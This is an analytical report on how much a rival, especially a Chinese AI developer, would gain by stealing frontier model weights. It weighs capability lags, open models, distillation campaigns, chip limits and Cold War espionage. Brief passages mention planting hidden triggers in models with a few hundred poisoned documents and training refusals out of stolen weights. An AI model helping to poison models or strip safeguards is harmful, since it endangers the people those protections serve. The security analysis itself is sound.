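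Open models can also score poorly because of how testers run them. Testers often use copies hosted by other companies to keep private questions away from a model's developer, and a faulty set-up can make a model slightly worse without anyone noticing. This would make the lag look longer, especially on private benchmarks. CAISI itself ran V4 Pro on cloud chips and checked its set-up by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores. Hosting restrictions limited UK AISI and CAISI to a small selection of tests for Kimi K3.

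These lags don't apply if the thief is itself a leading American developer. GPT-4 held first place on the ECI for about a year after March 2023, but Epoch AI finds that no model since has led for much more than three months. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place by October 2026, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had caught up with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 behind them. Stealing a rival's released model would save any of these three companies much less time than it would save a Chinese developer.

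### Whether the gap is closing

In July 2026 many people thought the gap between American and Chinese models had closed. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described how Kimi K3 had upset American estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. Fortune (2026) reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Claude Fable 5 until early 2027. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that Kimi K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a six-to-eight-month lag, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* These reactions were based mostly on tests on which Kimi K3 did well. On the ECI it scored 4.5 points below Fable 5, a small gap by recent standards but still several months of work.

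SemiAnalysis makes the best case for a longer trend, describing a cycle in which open models catch up faster each time. The first reasoning model stayed ahead of open models for 8.5 months. SemiAnalysis starts the next period with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, because it was the first model people could rely on for long tasks with tools. Kimi K2.6 matched it in 4.8 months. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same benchmarks, and open models took six months to match GPT-5.2's score.

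SemiAnalysis calls this a halving, which overstates the latest step. A fall from 8.5 months to 4.8 is 44%, and a fall to six is 29%. There have also been only three periods. SemiAnalysis has some doubts about its own scores too. Kimi K3 may beat Fable 5 on them, but SemiAnalysis's staff still prefer Fable 5 for daily work.

The Decoder reports that UK AISI's estimates of the gap on cyber tasks also fell, from between six and ten months at the start of 2025 to between four and seven. Barry's later estimate of six to seven months is at the top of the newer range. He used a different index, so his estimate doesn't show that the gap has widened again, but it gives no sign of further narrowing either.

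In October 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Robert Lea put the US lead over China at a record low of 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). The figure compares scores on LiveBench, a collection of questions and puzzles, where DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and the best Anthropic model scored 83.4. A percentage difference in scores is a poor measure of how far behind a rival is in time. The questions that remain near the top of a test are the hardest, and a two-point difference could take a week or a year to close. The gap is also larger when measured by errors, since DeepSeek's model lost about 14% more marks than Anthropic's.

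Other evidence suggests that the gap is widening. In the 17-benchmark comparison, the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and had grown by spring 2026 on both public and private tests. Epoch AI's estimate of open models' average lag also rose, from three months to four. That rise is weak evidence, because Epoch AI re-estimates old scores as new results come in. Its earlier edition puts OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 about 6 points apart, while the later one puts them less than 3 apart, so a 7-point gap in the earlier edition may not be smaller than an 8-point gap in the later one.

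The American releases of September 2026 then advanced the frontier quickly. Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, scored 166 on the ECI. If Kimi K3's preliminary score of 155.5 was about right, Moonshot's best model went from 4.5 points behind the best public American model to more than ten points behind in under seven weeks. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were even further ahead. Zhipu AI had released GLM-5.3 in the meantime, so the gap for open models as a whole may have been somewhat smaller.

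Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, followed in early November. On the fixed index that Raschka uses, it matched Fable 5.1 after 64 days, one of the shortest lags in his tracker. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open model had come out. A lag grows by a day each day until the next such release, so a figure from release day makes the rival look closer than it usually is.

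Kimi K3.1 Pro looks much weaker on the current Artificial Analysis index than on Raschka's fixed index. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* gives it 47 points in late November and Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 65, which puts Kimi 28% lower. On Raschka's index the two scored 337 and 368, a difference of 8%. Artificial Analysis had revised its index in the preceding weeks, adding tests on which Chinese models do worse, such as one for how often a model makes up answers. Tom's Hardware forecasts that the lag could reach nine months as Chinese developers lose access to chips and to American models' outputs. The six-to-seven-month lag it cites from Epoch AI covers only cybersecurity.

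The lag seems to be around half a year, shrinking after each major open release and then growing again. This fits the evidence better than a steady trend in either direction. On the ECI, scaling01's two fitted lines put China 6.1 months behind in July and show no sign of crossing. In December, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gave six and a half months, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gave six to seven, though ChinaTalk's estimate starts from Epoch AI's data and so isn't independent of it. American developers have far more computing power and money, but Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) says they "can't seem to pull away in capabilities".

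### Models that are not yet public

All these lags compare released models. Developers usually have a better model in-house, and a thief inside their networks could take that instead. SemiAnalysis reports that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. On 24 February 2026, six weeks before Mythos Preview launched, Anthropic's staff gained access to a version of it. The public had to wait until June for Fable 5, which scaling01 thinks is probably a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview.

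Nobody outside the companies has measured how much the delay between building and releasing models adds to the gap. ChinaTalk adds two months to Epoch AI's estimate of seven, reasoning that American developers hold their best models back while Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out. The two months are a personal estimate, and the true figure must change from week to week. Just before GPT-4's release, an estimate based on public models would have missed the seven months that OpenAI had already had it.

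## Open models, replication and distillation as substitutes for theft

A rival that trails the leader can download an open-weight model, work out for itself how the leader built its model, or train on that model's outputs. The better any of these works, the less the rival gains by stealing the leader's weights.

### Why a free model lowers the payoff

A free model can narrow the gap between the stolen model and the best one the thief could have without it. If the stolen model scores f on a capability index, the thief's own best model scores r and the best open-weight model scores o, then the gap is

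**G = f − max(r, o)**

where max(r, o) means whichever of the two is higher.

Suppose the stolen model scores 160. One rival has its own model at 152, a smaller company has one at 140, and a criminal gang has none. Then somebody publishes an open-weight model that scores 152. The first rival is still 8 points behind. The smaller company's gap falls from 20 points to 8, which cuts the value of earlier use from 13.3v to 2.1v if the company would catch up at 15 points a year either way. The gang, which had nothing, is now also 8 points behind. An open-weight model therefore lowers the payoff most for the thieves least able to build their own. It lowers the payoff for everyone only when it beats everyone's own models. An open-weight model that scored 156 would halve the gap for all three and, at the same catch-up speed, cut the value of earlier use to about 0.5v.

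Banerjee considers the resale of stolen weights to another state, which he supposes might pay $100 million or more. He doubts they would be worth that much, because open models are close behind and the buyer couldn't make money by selling access to the model and would learn little from the weights about how to build the next one. He also assumes that the only buyers would be countries already racing to build advanced AI, and those probably have the best models of their own. For earlier use alone to be worth $100 million, a buyer 8 points behind and gaining 15 points a year would have to value each point of capability at about $47 million a year.

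Banerjee assumes open models are only about two months behind, though, while most estimates of the gap are four to eight months. By the earlier formula, a six-month lead is worth nine times as much as a two-month lead at the same catch-up speed.

Open models can substitute for theft only while developers keep releasing them. In April 2026, Epoch AI described how often developers change their minds about doing so. Alibaba published most of its models but kept the best ones closed. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in 2024, but by 2026 the company was reportedly planning a closed successor, and it then said it would "eventually" offer open versions. Baidu went the other way and opened its models after DeepSeek released R1. If the leading Chinese developers stopped publishing their weights, their own gaps to the frontier would stay the same, but the smaller company and the gang would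 start to fall behind.

### Copying what others have shown to work

Other companies couldn't be sure that building a reasoning model would be worth the effort until OpenAI released o1, which helps explain why they followed so quickly. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one developer has done something, the others know it's possible and put much more work into it. They also pick up some of the method from gossip, published hints and researchers who change jobs.

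Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic had reasoning models working about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. OpenAI probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the real delay would have been longer. DeepSeek may have trained R1 with about a tenth of the computing power used for o1, but Epoch AI calls its estimate for o1 a speculative guess.

The academics who nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2 in seven months knew its general design, but not its exact architecture or how Google DeepMind had trained it. Their model, RoseTTAFold, scored about 80% on a measure of how well predicted protein shapes match the real ones, compared with about 90% for AlphaFold 2, and took roughly half as much computing power to train. DeepMind published its full method on the day RoseTTAFold came out. Someone who had stolen AlphaFold 2's weights at the start would have had a better model than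 RoseTTAFold seven months earlier.

Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner (1981), in *Imitation Costs and Patents*, studied 48 new products in older industries such as chemicals, drugs and electronics. On average, copying a product cost about 65% of what the original had cost and took about 70% of the time. At those rates, imitating a $500 million model that took two years to develop would cost $325 million and take about 17 months. AI imitators seem to save more, but the comparison overstates their savings because the 1981 figures cover everything from research to product launch, while the estimates for R1 and o1 cover only the computing power for training.

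Epoch AI doubts that followers with a tenth of the leader's computing power can keep up. As evidence, it cites an economic estimate that a firm's market value rises by only 2–3% when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%. It also points out that leaders copy followers, especially when followers publish their models.

These are good reasons to think copying won't put a follower ahead, but they matter less for the payoff from theft, because the stolen model stays as it is while the leader improves.

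### Training on another model's answers

Distillation gives a rival more than the knowledge that something is possible. The rival collects questions in the field it cares about, has a stronger model (the teacher) answer them, and throws out the bad answers. It then trains its own model (the student) to predict the good answers word by word, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The student learns more if the answers include the teacher's reasoning. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, says many US developers hide their models' reasoning for this reason. A teacher can also clean up the student's training data or grade its work.

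Distillation datasets can be small. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (Khaleej Times, 2026), which reports a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which researchers took about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them, and ended up with 10,750 examples in two languages for training one of Alibaba's Qwen models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method was attractive because the result of one expensive query could be used repeatedly. American companies also distil their own models. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that Google distils its Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini ones.

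Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, explains that distillation originally meant training a student model on the probability the teacher gives to every possible next word. A company that sells access to a model doesn't provide enough information for that, so outsiders have to train on the model's text instead. A thief who had the weights could read all the probabilities and ask as many questions as its chips allowed. Theft would therefore make distillation work better, which is useful to a thief that wants a smaller model that's cheaper to run.

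Supervised fine-tuning is only the start of building a strong reasoning model. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, in which the student model tries problems whose answers a program can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The student has to learn from its own attempts, so another model's answers can't replace them. Producing those attempts takes most of the computing power at this stage.

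Beren (2026), who works at the AI developer Zyphra, thinks people overrate distillation. He argues that it mainly gives the student enough initial skill to get some problems right, and that reinforcement learning then produces the big gains. A model can also learn without that initial help. When DeepSeek developed R1, it also trained a version by reinforcement learning alone, with no examples of reasoning to imitate. This worked, though it was less efficient and gave slightly odd results.

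Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, agrees that distillation has become less important as developers have done more reinforcement learning. He thinks it helps most when a model moves into a field where it's weak, such as research-level physics. But researchers have often found that distilling from a particular teacher model makes the student worse, and the best teacher is often an unexpected, smaller model.

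### How much distillation saves

DeepSeek distilled R1 into several of Alibaba's Qwen models, using 800,000 examples. Epoch AI compares the results on two sets of competition mathematics problems, AIME and MATH, and on the GPQA science questions. The sizes below count only active parameters, the weights a model uses for each token. R1 stores many more.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
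|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, distilled | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, distilled | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen, distilled | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, distilled | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

All the distilled models did worse than R1, and the smallest did much worse. The smallest scored 86% as high as R1 on MATH but only 36% as high on AIME. Somebody who looked only at MATH would think distillation had reproduced nearly all of R1's ability.

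The estimated savings vary just as much. Epoch AI finds that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed to reach a given score by several times on GPQA and by a factor of a hundred or more on MATH. It then looks for models that kept their abilities across many subjects. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. OpenAI's mini models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they come from. People preferred GPT-5's answers to GPT-5-mini's only about 56% of the time, but the mini models do noticeably worse on questions that depend on remembering facts.

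Epoch AI makes a "weak" guess that distillation lets a developer get close to the frontier in all areas with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. Developers who want only a narrow skill can save much more.

Distillation reduces how much money a rival would save by stealing the weights. If half the cost of a $500 million model is computing power, and distillation cuts that half fivefold, a rival can build something similar for $300 million, so theft would save it at most that much. The distilled model would probably also be a little worse than the original, especially on subjects that benchmarks don't cover, and a thief would get the extra quality as well.

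### The 2026 allegations

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. They mostly targeted reasoning, coding and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

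Interconnects estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to make a real difference to a model's post-training. DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion to distil R1 into the Qwen models. But DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude were less than a fifth of the number of examples it used for that distillation, and Interconnects expects them to have had a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model.

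The accusations grew over the year. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that a White House memo in April blamed groups based mostly in China for extracting capabilities from American models. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic later claimed Alibaba had 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between April and June, more than the first three companies combined. Osmonbekov (2026), in Fortune, described such extraction as a cheaper way to close the gap than stealing servers or smuggling chips.

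The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory followed in September. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the advisory accuses six companies of using billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, with Beijing's tacit encouragement but not on its orders. CNN reports that the agencies concluded from the campaigns' scale and sophistication that distillation was "the critical core" of these companies' development.

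China's embassy in Washington called the American claims a deliberate attack on Chinese progress in AI, and Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said the progress came from self-reliance and strength in science. Chinese officials had been less dismissive in private. Khaleej Times reports that at a meeting in July they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, which sounds more like defending the practice than denying that it happens.

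Moonshot has denied that the gains in Kimi K3 came from distillation and credits changes to the model's architecture, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The advisory names Claude Fable 5 as one of 18 American models that Moonshot distilled for its Kimi models. Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have made much difference to Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced the following month.

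The developers' logs are reasonable evidence of how much text the Chinese companies collected, but not of how much that text improved their models. CNAS argues that companies in such a competitive market would be making a remarkable mistake if they invested this much in something that didn't work. That is a good reason to think distillation helps, but not that it helps a lot, since even a technique that saved a tenth of the cost would be worth using. CNAS says that measuring the benefit would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. That would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and outsiders have neither the model nor the data.

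### Whether distillation explains the steady lag

In *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, a paper for the America First Policy Institute, Mahmood (2026) thinks distillation has a large effect on the American lead. The best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind the best American ones since early 2025. Mahmood argues that such a regular lag looks more like the result of Chinese developers distilling each new American model than of independent innovation. He suggests that without distillation the American lead might be far longer than seven months.

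Another explanation, from Epoch AI, is that computing power matters most. Epoch guesses that the gap in computing power between American and Chinese developers hasn't changed much, so the gap in capability hasn't either. A steady lag fits both explanations, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

The length of the lag might. Suppose a rival has k times less computing power than the leader, its computing power grows g-fold a year, and better methods cut the amount needed to build a given model a-fold a year. The rival can match the leader's model after

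**log k / log(ag) years**

Epoch AI estimates k at about ten, and its best guess for a is also ten. If we assume g is three, the rival is 8.1 months behind without distillation. If distillation cuts the computing power it needs by a further factor of three, it is 4.2 months behind. The measured lag of around half a year is between the two, which would suggest that distillation is part of the reason the rival isn't further behind.

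The inputs are too uncertain to rely on this. Raising a from 2 to 50, the two ends of Epoch AI's range, cuts the lag without distillation from 15 months to 5.5. The estimates of a may also already include some savings from distillation. And k depends on who is being compared. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* cites a Federal Reserve analysis that gives the United States 74% of the world's high-end AI computing power and China 14%, a ratio of about 5.3. Using that ratio for k and leaving the other numbers unchanged gives a lag of 5.9 months without distillation.

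It is unclear how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up with American ones. Chinese models come closer in coding and science than in abstract reasoning, perhaps because coding and science are easier to distil, but CNAS points out that Chinese developers may simply have put their limited resources into the most useful skills. A US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data.

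A better test would be to cut off distillation, and something like this began in late 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had made their models harder to distil, and Zhipu AI missed the November release it had planned for its next flagship, GLM-5.5. An unnamed source quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) said the new safeguards were partly responsible. But on 19 November an American rule also began to restrict Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centres. The source expected this to delay GLM-5.5 further. People close to Moonshot said that losing all overseas computing power could stretch the time between its major releases from six months to a year or more.

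Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation should mainly affect smaller updates, which depend on post-training, while the chip rule should affect flagships, which need long pre-training runs. Zhipu AI's releases so far don't fit this prediction very well. GLM-5.4, a smaller update built on an existing model, came out on 23 November, but safeguards against distillation reportedly helped delay the flagship. One company's schedule over a few weeks is weak evidence, though. Distillation probably helps Chinese developers keep up with much less computing power, but nobody has shown that their lag would be far longer without it.

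### When distillation can replace theft

Distilling a model requires access to it, which the model's owner can withdraw. When OpenAI and Anthropic shut Moonshot out, it reportedly turned to models from Google and Meta (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). Open-weight models can also serve as teachers, and nobody can withdraw them once they are public. Thinking Machines, an American developer, used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning its own model (Sequoia Capital, *America’s Open-Model Paradox*). A leader can therefore make its own best model harder to distil, but it can't stop rivals from distilling models that are nearly as good.

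Interconnected expects that losing distillation for good would only temporarily set back the Chinese companies that rely on it. It expects independent companies to suffer most, because big technology companies have plenty of their own data. Beren also thinks Chinese developers could hire experts to write training examples, as American developers already do, although this is slower and costs much more.

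Distillation comes closest to replacing theft when a developer already has a good model, has enough chips for its own reinforcement learning, and wants a particular skill, such as coding, that is visible in a teacher model's answers. The developer might take a few months longer than a thief, but it would end up with a model it knows how to improve.

Distillation narrows the gap but does not close it for a developer that wants to match the whole model. If a rival is 8 points behind and gaining 15 points a year, having the leader's model early is worth 2.1v. If distillation raises the rival's speed to 20 points a year, that value falls to 1.6v. If distillation has also already halved the gap, the value falls to 0.4v. These speeds are invented, but they illustrate why a rival that distils well has less reason to steal, though it still has some.

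Distillation is little help in copying a dangerous skill that the developer's safeguards block, because a student model can't learn much from refusals, but someone with the weights could train the refusals away. Distillation also doesn't work on a model that the developer keeps internal.

A gang that can't train a frontier model can't use distillation directly. It can still benefit when somebody else distils a strong model and publishes the weights. That raises o, the score of the best free model, and lowers the gain from theft for everyone who doesn't have a better model.

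## What a thief needs besides the weights

Besides the weights, a thief needs chips and software to run the model, and people who can get it working. A rival that is far behind probably has less of all this, so beyond some point a wider lead may add nothing to the value of the theft, or even reduce it. The formula for the value of earlier use leaves this out, because it assumes that a thief can do as much with a stolen model as with one of its own.

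### When running a model costs more than training it

Ord argues that stealing weights saves a smaller share of the total cost as developers spend more on inference to get better results. Suppose a model costs $0.5 billion to train and $2 billion to run. A rival that trained and ran an equal model would pay $2.5 billion, so stealing the weights would save it 20%. If the running costs were $5 billion, theft would save it 9%.

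But the thief saves $0.5 billion in both cases. It would pay the same running costs if it had trained an equal model itself, so those costs don't change what it gains by stealing. They do matter if the thief can't afford them or already has a model that is cheaper to run. If its own model could do nearly the same work for $2 billion, running the stolen one for $5 billion would cost an extra $3 billion, six times what it saved on training.

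Ord's argument applies to thieves who want to use the model about as widely as its developer does. He cites Amodei's estimate that the chips used to train a frontier model could afterwards run millions of copies of it. If each copy needed 100 times as much computing power, the same chips could run tens of thousands. A rival with a tenth as many chips could run thousands, which would be too few to serve the public but plenty for a spy agency searching software for flaws.

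Extra computing power at inference can also make up for weaker weights. By Ord's rule of thumb, using ten times as much computing power at inference improves results about as much as using five times as much in pre-training. A rival that trained its model with a fifth of the leader's computing power could therefore catch up on some tasks by using ten times as much on each one. This works best for tasks such as mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and many techniques stop improving with extra computing power at some point. It is also a poor option for a rival that is short of chips, which might gain more from stolen weights because a better model needs less inference to get the same result.

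### Whether training has levelled off

Ord's conclusion depends on his premise that training stays at about GPT-4's level. The premise seemed plausible in early 2025, when unnamed employees of leading developers were telling reporters that much larger training runs had brought only modest gains.

In June 2026, CNAS put the cost of a training run at hundreds of millions of dollars, up from the $78 million reported for GPT-4, and cited a projection that it would pass $1 billion by 2027. If training costs in the earlier example rose to $1 billion and running costs rose to $5 billion, a thief would save 17% of the total instead of 9%. That share shrinks only if running costs grow faster than training costs.

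Developers now also use a lot of inference during training, a possibility that Ord considered separately. His example is AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go. It played 25,000 games against itself, searching through possible moves and replies before each turn, which made it play better than it otherwise could. Its developers then trained it to choose the same moves without the search, and repeated the process with the improved version. CNAS describes language model developers doing something similar when they use one model's answers to train the next.

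A thief gets the benefit of the computing power that the developer spends on improving the model, because the results end up in the weights. Ord's argument therefore applies only to the computing power spent on answering customers' requests. The plateau he imagined doesn't seem to have happened, so his argument is a weak reason to expect stolen weights to lose value.

### China's shortage of chips

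According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. American companies are building data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each, while export controls and a weaker domestic chip industry hold Chinese companies back.

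Part of the shortage seems to be China's own choice. Lohn, a Georgetown University researcher, told a US government commission in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (2026) that Chinese companies have smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips. The United States loosened its export controls in late 2025, but by April 2026 China had bought none of the newly permitted chips, according to the US commerce secretary. Lohn thinks China's government wants to build up its own chipmakers even if that means shortages in the meantime.

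A shortage of chips can make theft more or less valuable. The shortage slows the rival's own progress, so stolen weights save it more time, but it also limits how many copies of the stolen model the rival can run. If a rival 8 points behind could gain only 10 points a year instead of 15, the value of earlier use would rise from 2.1v to 3.2v. If the shortage also halved what the rival got out of the model, the value would fall to 1.6v. In this example, the shortage makes theft less valuable if it cuts what the rival gets out of the model by more than a third.

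A leading Chinese developer could probably use a stolen model quite widely, because the chips that train a large model can also run one. It could free those chips by cancelling its next training run. A country or company that has never trained a large model would have to buy or rent chips.

### Getting an unfamiliar model to run

A file of weights consists of many tables of numbers. To run the model, a thief has to know how the tables fit together and which activation function the developer used, which is the simple rule each unit applies to its input before passing the result on. The thief also needs the tokeniser, which converts text into the numbers the model works with.

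The forum thread *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture* discusses how hard it would be to work out a model's architecture from its weights. One commenter points out that the file would at least list the tables of weights and their sizes, and probably give them helpful names. A thief could try the standard activation functions one at a time and keep whichever gave the best benchmark results. But the commenter thinks a frontier model would have too many tables for anyone to work out the whole design by trying every combination.

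Another commenter guesses that the work could take anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many new ideas the developer put into the model's design. The same commenter says that getting Gemma, an open-weight model from Google, to run properly took a fair amount of work, even with a paper describing it and a faulty version of the code.

A thief probably wouldn't have to start from nothing, however. Several people in the thread reply that anyone who can steal the weights can very likely steal at least some of the code too. This makes sense, because the developer's servers need both to run the model. An insider who copied only the weights would be an exception. Even with the code, a thief whose chips differed from the developer's would have to adapt it, and if this were done badly, the model might run slowly or give worse answers.

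The thief also has to decide whether to trust the model. Lohn says researchers have used as few as 250 documents to plant hidden triggers in models, and that fear of such tricks may be one reason China's government is wary of relying on American AI. He also says leaked Anthropic code contained a routine for poisoning models built to copy its product. A government that stole weights would have similar reasons to test them carefully before using them for anything important, and that testing takes time and skilled people.

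### Learning to build the next model

A thief could run a stolen model for years without learning how to train its successor, because the weights contain no record of how the developer rewarded good answers or which ideas it tried and dropped. Epoch AI found that AI companies spend most of their computing power on experiments. What they learn from a failed experiment may not affect the final weights.

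Some of this knowledge may exist only in people's heads. When the US Navy began refurbishing nuclear warheads in the 1990s, it could no longer make a material code-named Fogbank, because the people who had made it in the 1980s had left without writing down how. The Washington Post's *Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?* (2019) reports that reproducing it took more than a decade and $69 million. Former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors concluded more generally that knowledge that cannot be written down is very hard to steal.

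Companies are writing down more of what they know, though. Lohn's example is the machines that print the most advanced computer chips. These are hard to build even from stolen designs, and keeping one running takes decades of experience that engineers carry in their heads. As companies reorganise their work around AI agents, they put more of that experience into files that the agents can read and a hacker could copy. AI developers probably have more of their know-how in this form than most companies. If so, a thief who spent months inside a developer's network might take a good part of the recipe as well as the weights.

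### What East Germany gained from spying

The best evidence on how much stolen technology helps those who are behind comes from East Germany. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) studied what informants in the West sent to the Stasi, the East German security ministry, between 1970 and 1989. The Stasi's database covers 189,725 pieces of information, each with a date, source and keywords. Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords to match the information to 16 industries. They then compared how much information each industry received with how its total factor productivity changed relative to the same industry in West Germany. Total factor productivity is how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital.

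Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without East German spying, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War, or about 30% in 1989 instead of about 35%. Glitz and Meyersson (2017), an earlier version of the paper, implies a drop of only about 6%, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The earlier version also found that the spying had no clear effect on the productivity gaps between West Germany and 18 other developed countries, which never received the stolen information. This makes it less likely that the main result is a coincidence.

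The benefit depended heavily on how far behind an industry was. The 2017 version sorts the cases into four groups by productivity gap. The table shows how much one more piece of information per million euros of output reduced the ratio of West to East German productivity over the next three years.

| How far behind the industry was | Reduction in the ratio |
|---|---|
| Closest quarter | 32% |
| Second quarter | 12% |
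| Third quarter | 6% |
| Furthest quarter | 3% (indistinguishable from zero) |

Glitz and Meyersson suggest that engineers in the industries closest to West Germany's level were better able to use what they received. Earlier studies had found that ordinary research, by contrast, paid off more in industries that were further behind.

Even so, an industry that was far behind could benefit if it received enough stolen information. East German spies targeted electronics and computing most of all. West German productivity in that industry rose from about 4.8 times the East German level in 1972 to 5.2 times in 1989, but without the spying it would have reached about 6.6 times.

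Spying also reduced East Germany's own research. Industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. In the 2017 simulation, if the spying had never happened, extra domestic research would have made up about a quarter of the resulting loss. An AI developer with stolen weights might also neglect its own research and fall further behind once the stolen model became outdated.

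Most of the stolen information made little difference. Of the items that the Stasi graded, it rated only 2.8% "very valuable", but these had by far the largest effect. A frontier model's weights would surely belong in that group, so they might help a thief far more than the average East German report did. Barcelona School of Economics' *The benefits of industrial espionage* gives other reasons why the results may not apply today. East Germany had a planned economy and faced a trade embargo, and spying has changed a great deal since then. But the article suggests that the results may still apply to countries with strong central governments, such as China and Russia.

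### Why stolen designs are hard to use

Stolen military technology has often disappointed the thief too. Gilli and Gilli (2018), in *Why China has not Caught up yet*, argue that modern weapons have become too complex to copy easily. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s, and each one can interfere with others. Copying one requires laboratories, test sites and experienced engineers of the country's own, which economists together call absorptive capacity. Germany quickly matched Britain's new battleships before the First World War, but China has struggled to match the American F-22 fighter despite having far more opportunities to steal information about it.

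The Soviet Union often couldn't use the technology it stole. A spy ring gave it information on how the US Navy made quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines weren't accurate enough to make them. The Soviets also obtained plans for the Concorde airliner that their industry couldn't use. According to The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017), technology that Soviet spies acquired often led to technical dead ends.

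A thief with propeller plans still has to make the propeller. Stolen weights avoid most of this difficulty because they are the finished product, and a thief can use them without being able to make anything like them. A rival far behind could therefore probably do more with a stolen model than the history of espionage suggests.

Gilli and Gilli's argument applies much better to training the next model, which takes experience and equipment that weights don't provide. In their Washington Post article, Gilli and Gilli say stolen information helps most when a country is "almost there" and has only a few problems left to solve. For a developer that already trains models nearly as good as the leader's, a few stolen training methods might be enough to solve the remaining problems.

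### When a wider lead stops adding to the payoff

These limits suggest that the payoff could rise with the lead at first, because theft saves more time, and then fall as the thief becomes less able to use what it took. This is an inference from the formula and from past espionage, and nobody has measured it for AI models.

The formula can include this limit if u is the share of the stolen model's value that the thief is able to get out of it:

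**value of earlier use = u × vG²/(2s)**

When the gap doubles, the payoff falls only if u drops by more than three-quarters. The threshold is one-half for a rival that could close any gap with a single training run.

Suppose u falls in a straight line from 100% when there is no gap to zero when the gap reaches 48 points, an invented figure that is twice the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the ECI. The table uses a catch-up speed of 15 points a year.

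| Gap | Share the thief can use | Value if it could use everything | Value with this limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 83% | 2.1v | 1.8v |
| 16 points | 67% | 8.5v | 5.7v |
| 24 points | 50% | 19.2v | 9.6v |
| 32 points | 33% | 34.1v | 11.4v |
| 40 points | 17% | 53.3v | 8.9v |

The payoff peaks at a gap of 32 points. With a straight-line fall, the peak is always at two-thirds of the gap at which the model becomes useless to the thief. For the peak to come at 8 points, the model would have to be useless to a rival 12 points behind. That is very unlikely for the leading Chinese developers. Moonshot was more than ten points behind in September 2026, and it already trained and ran large models of its own. For developers like Moonshot, a wider lead almost certainly still makes theft more valuable.

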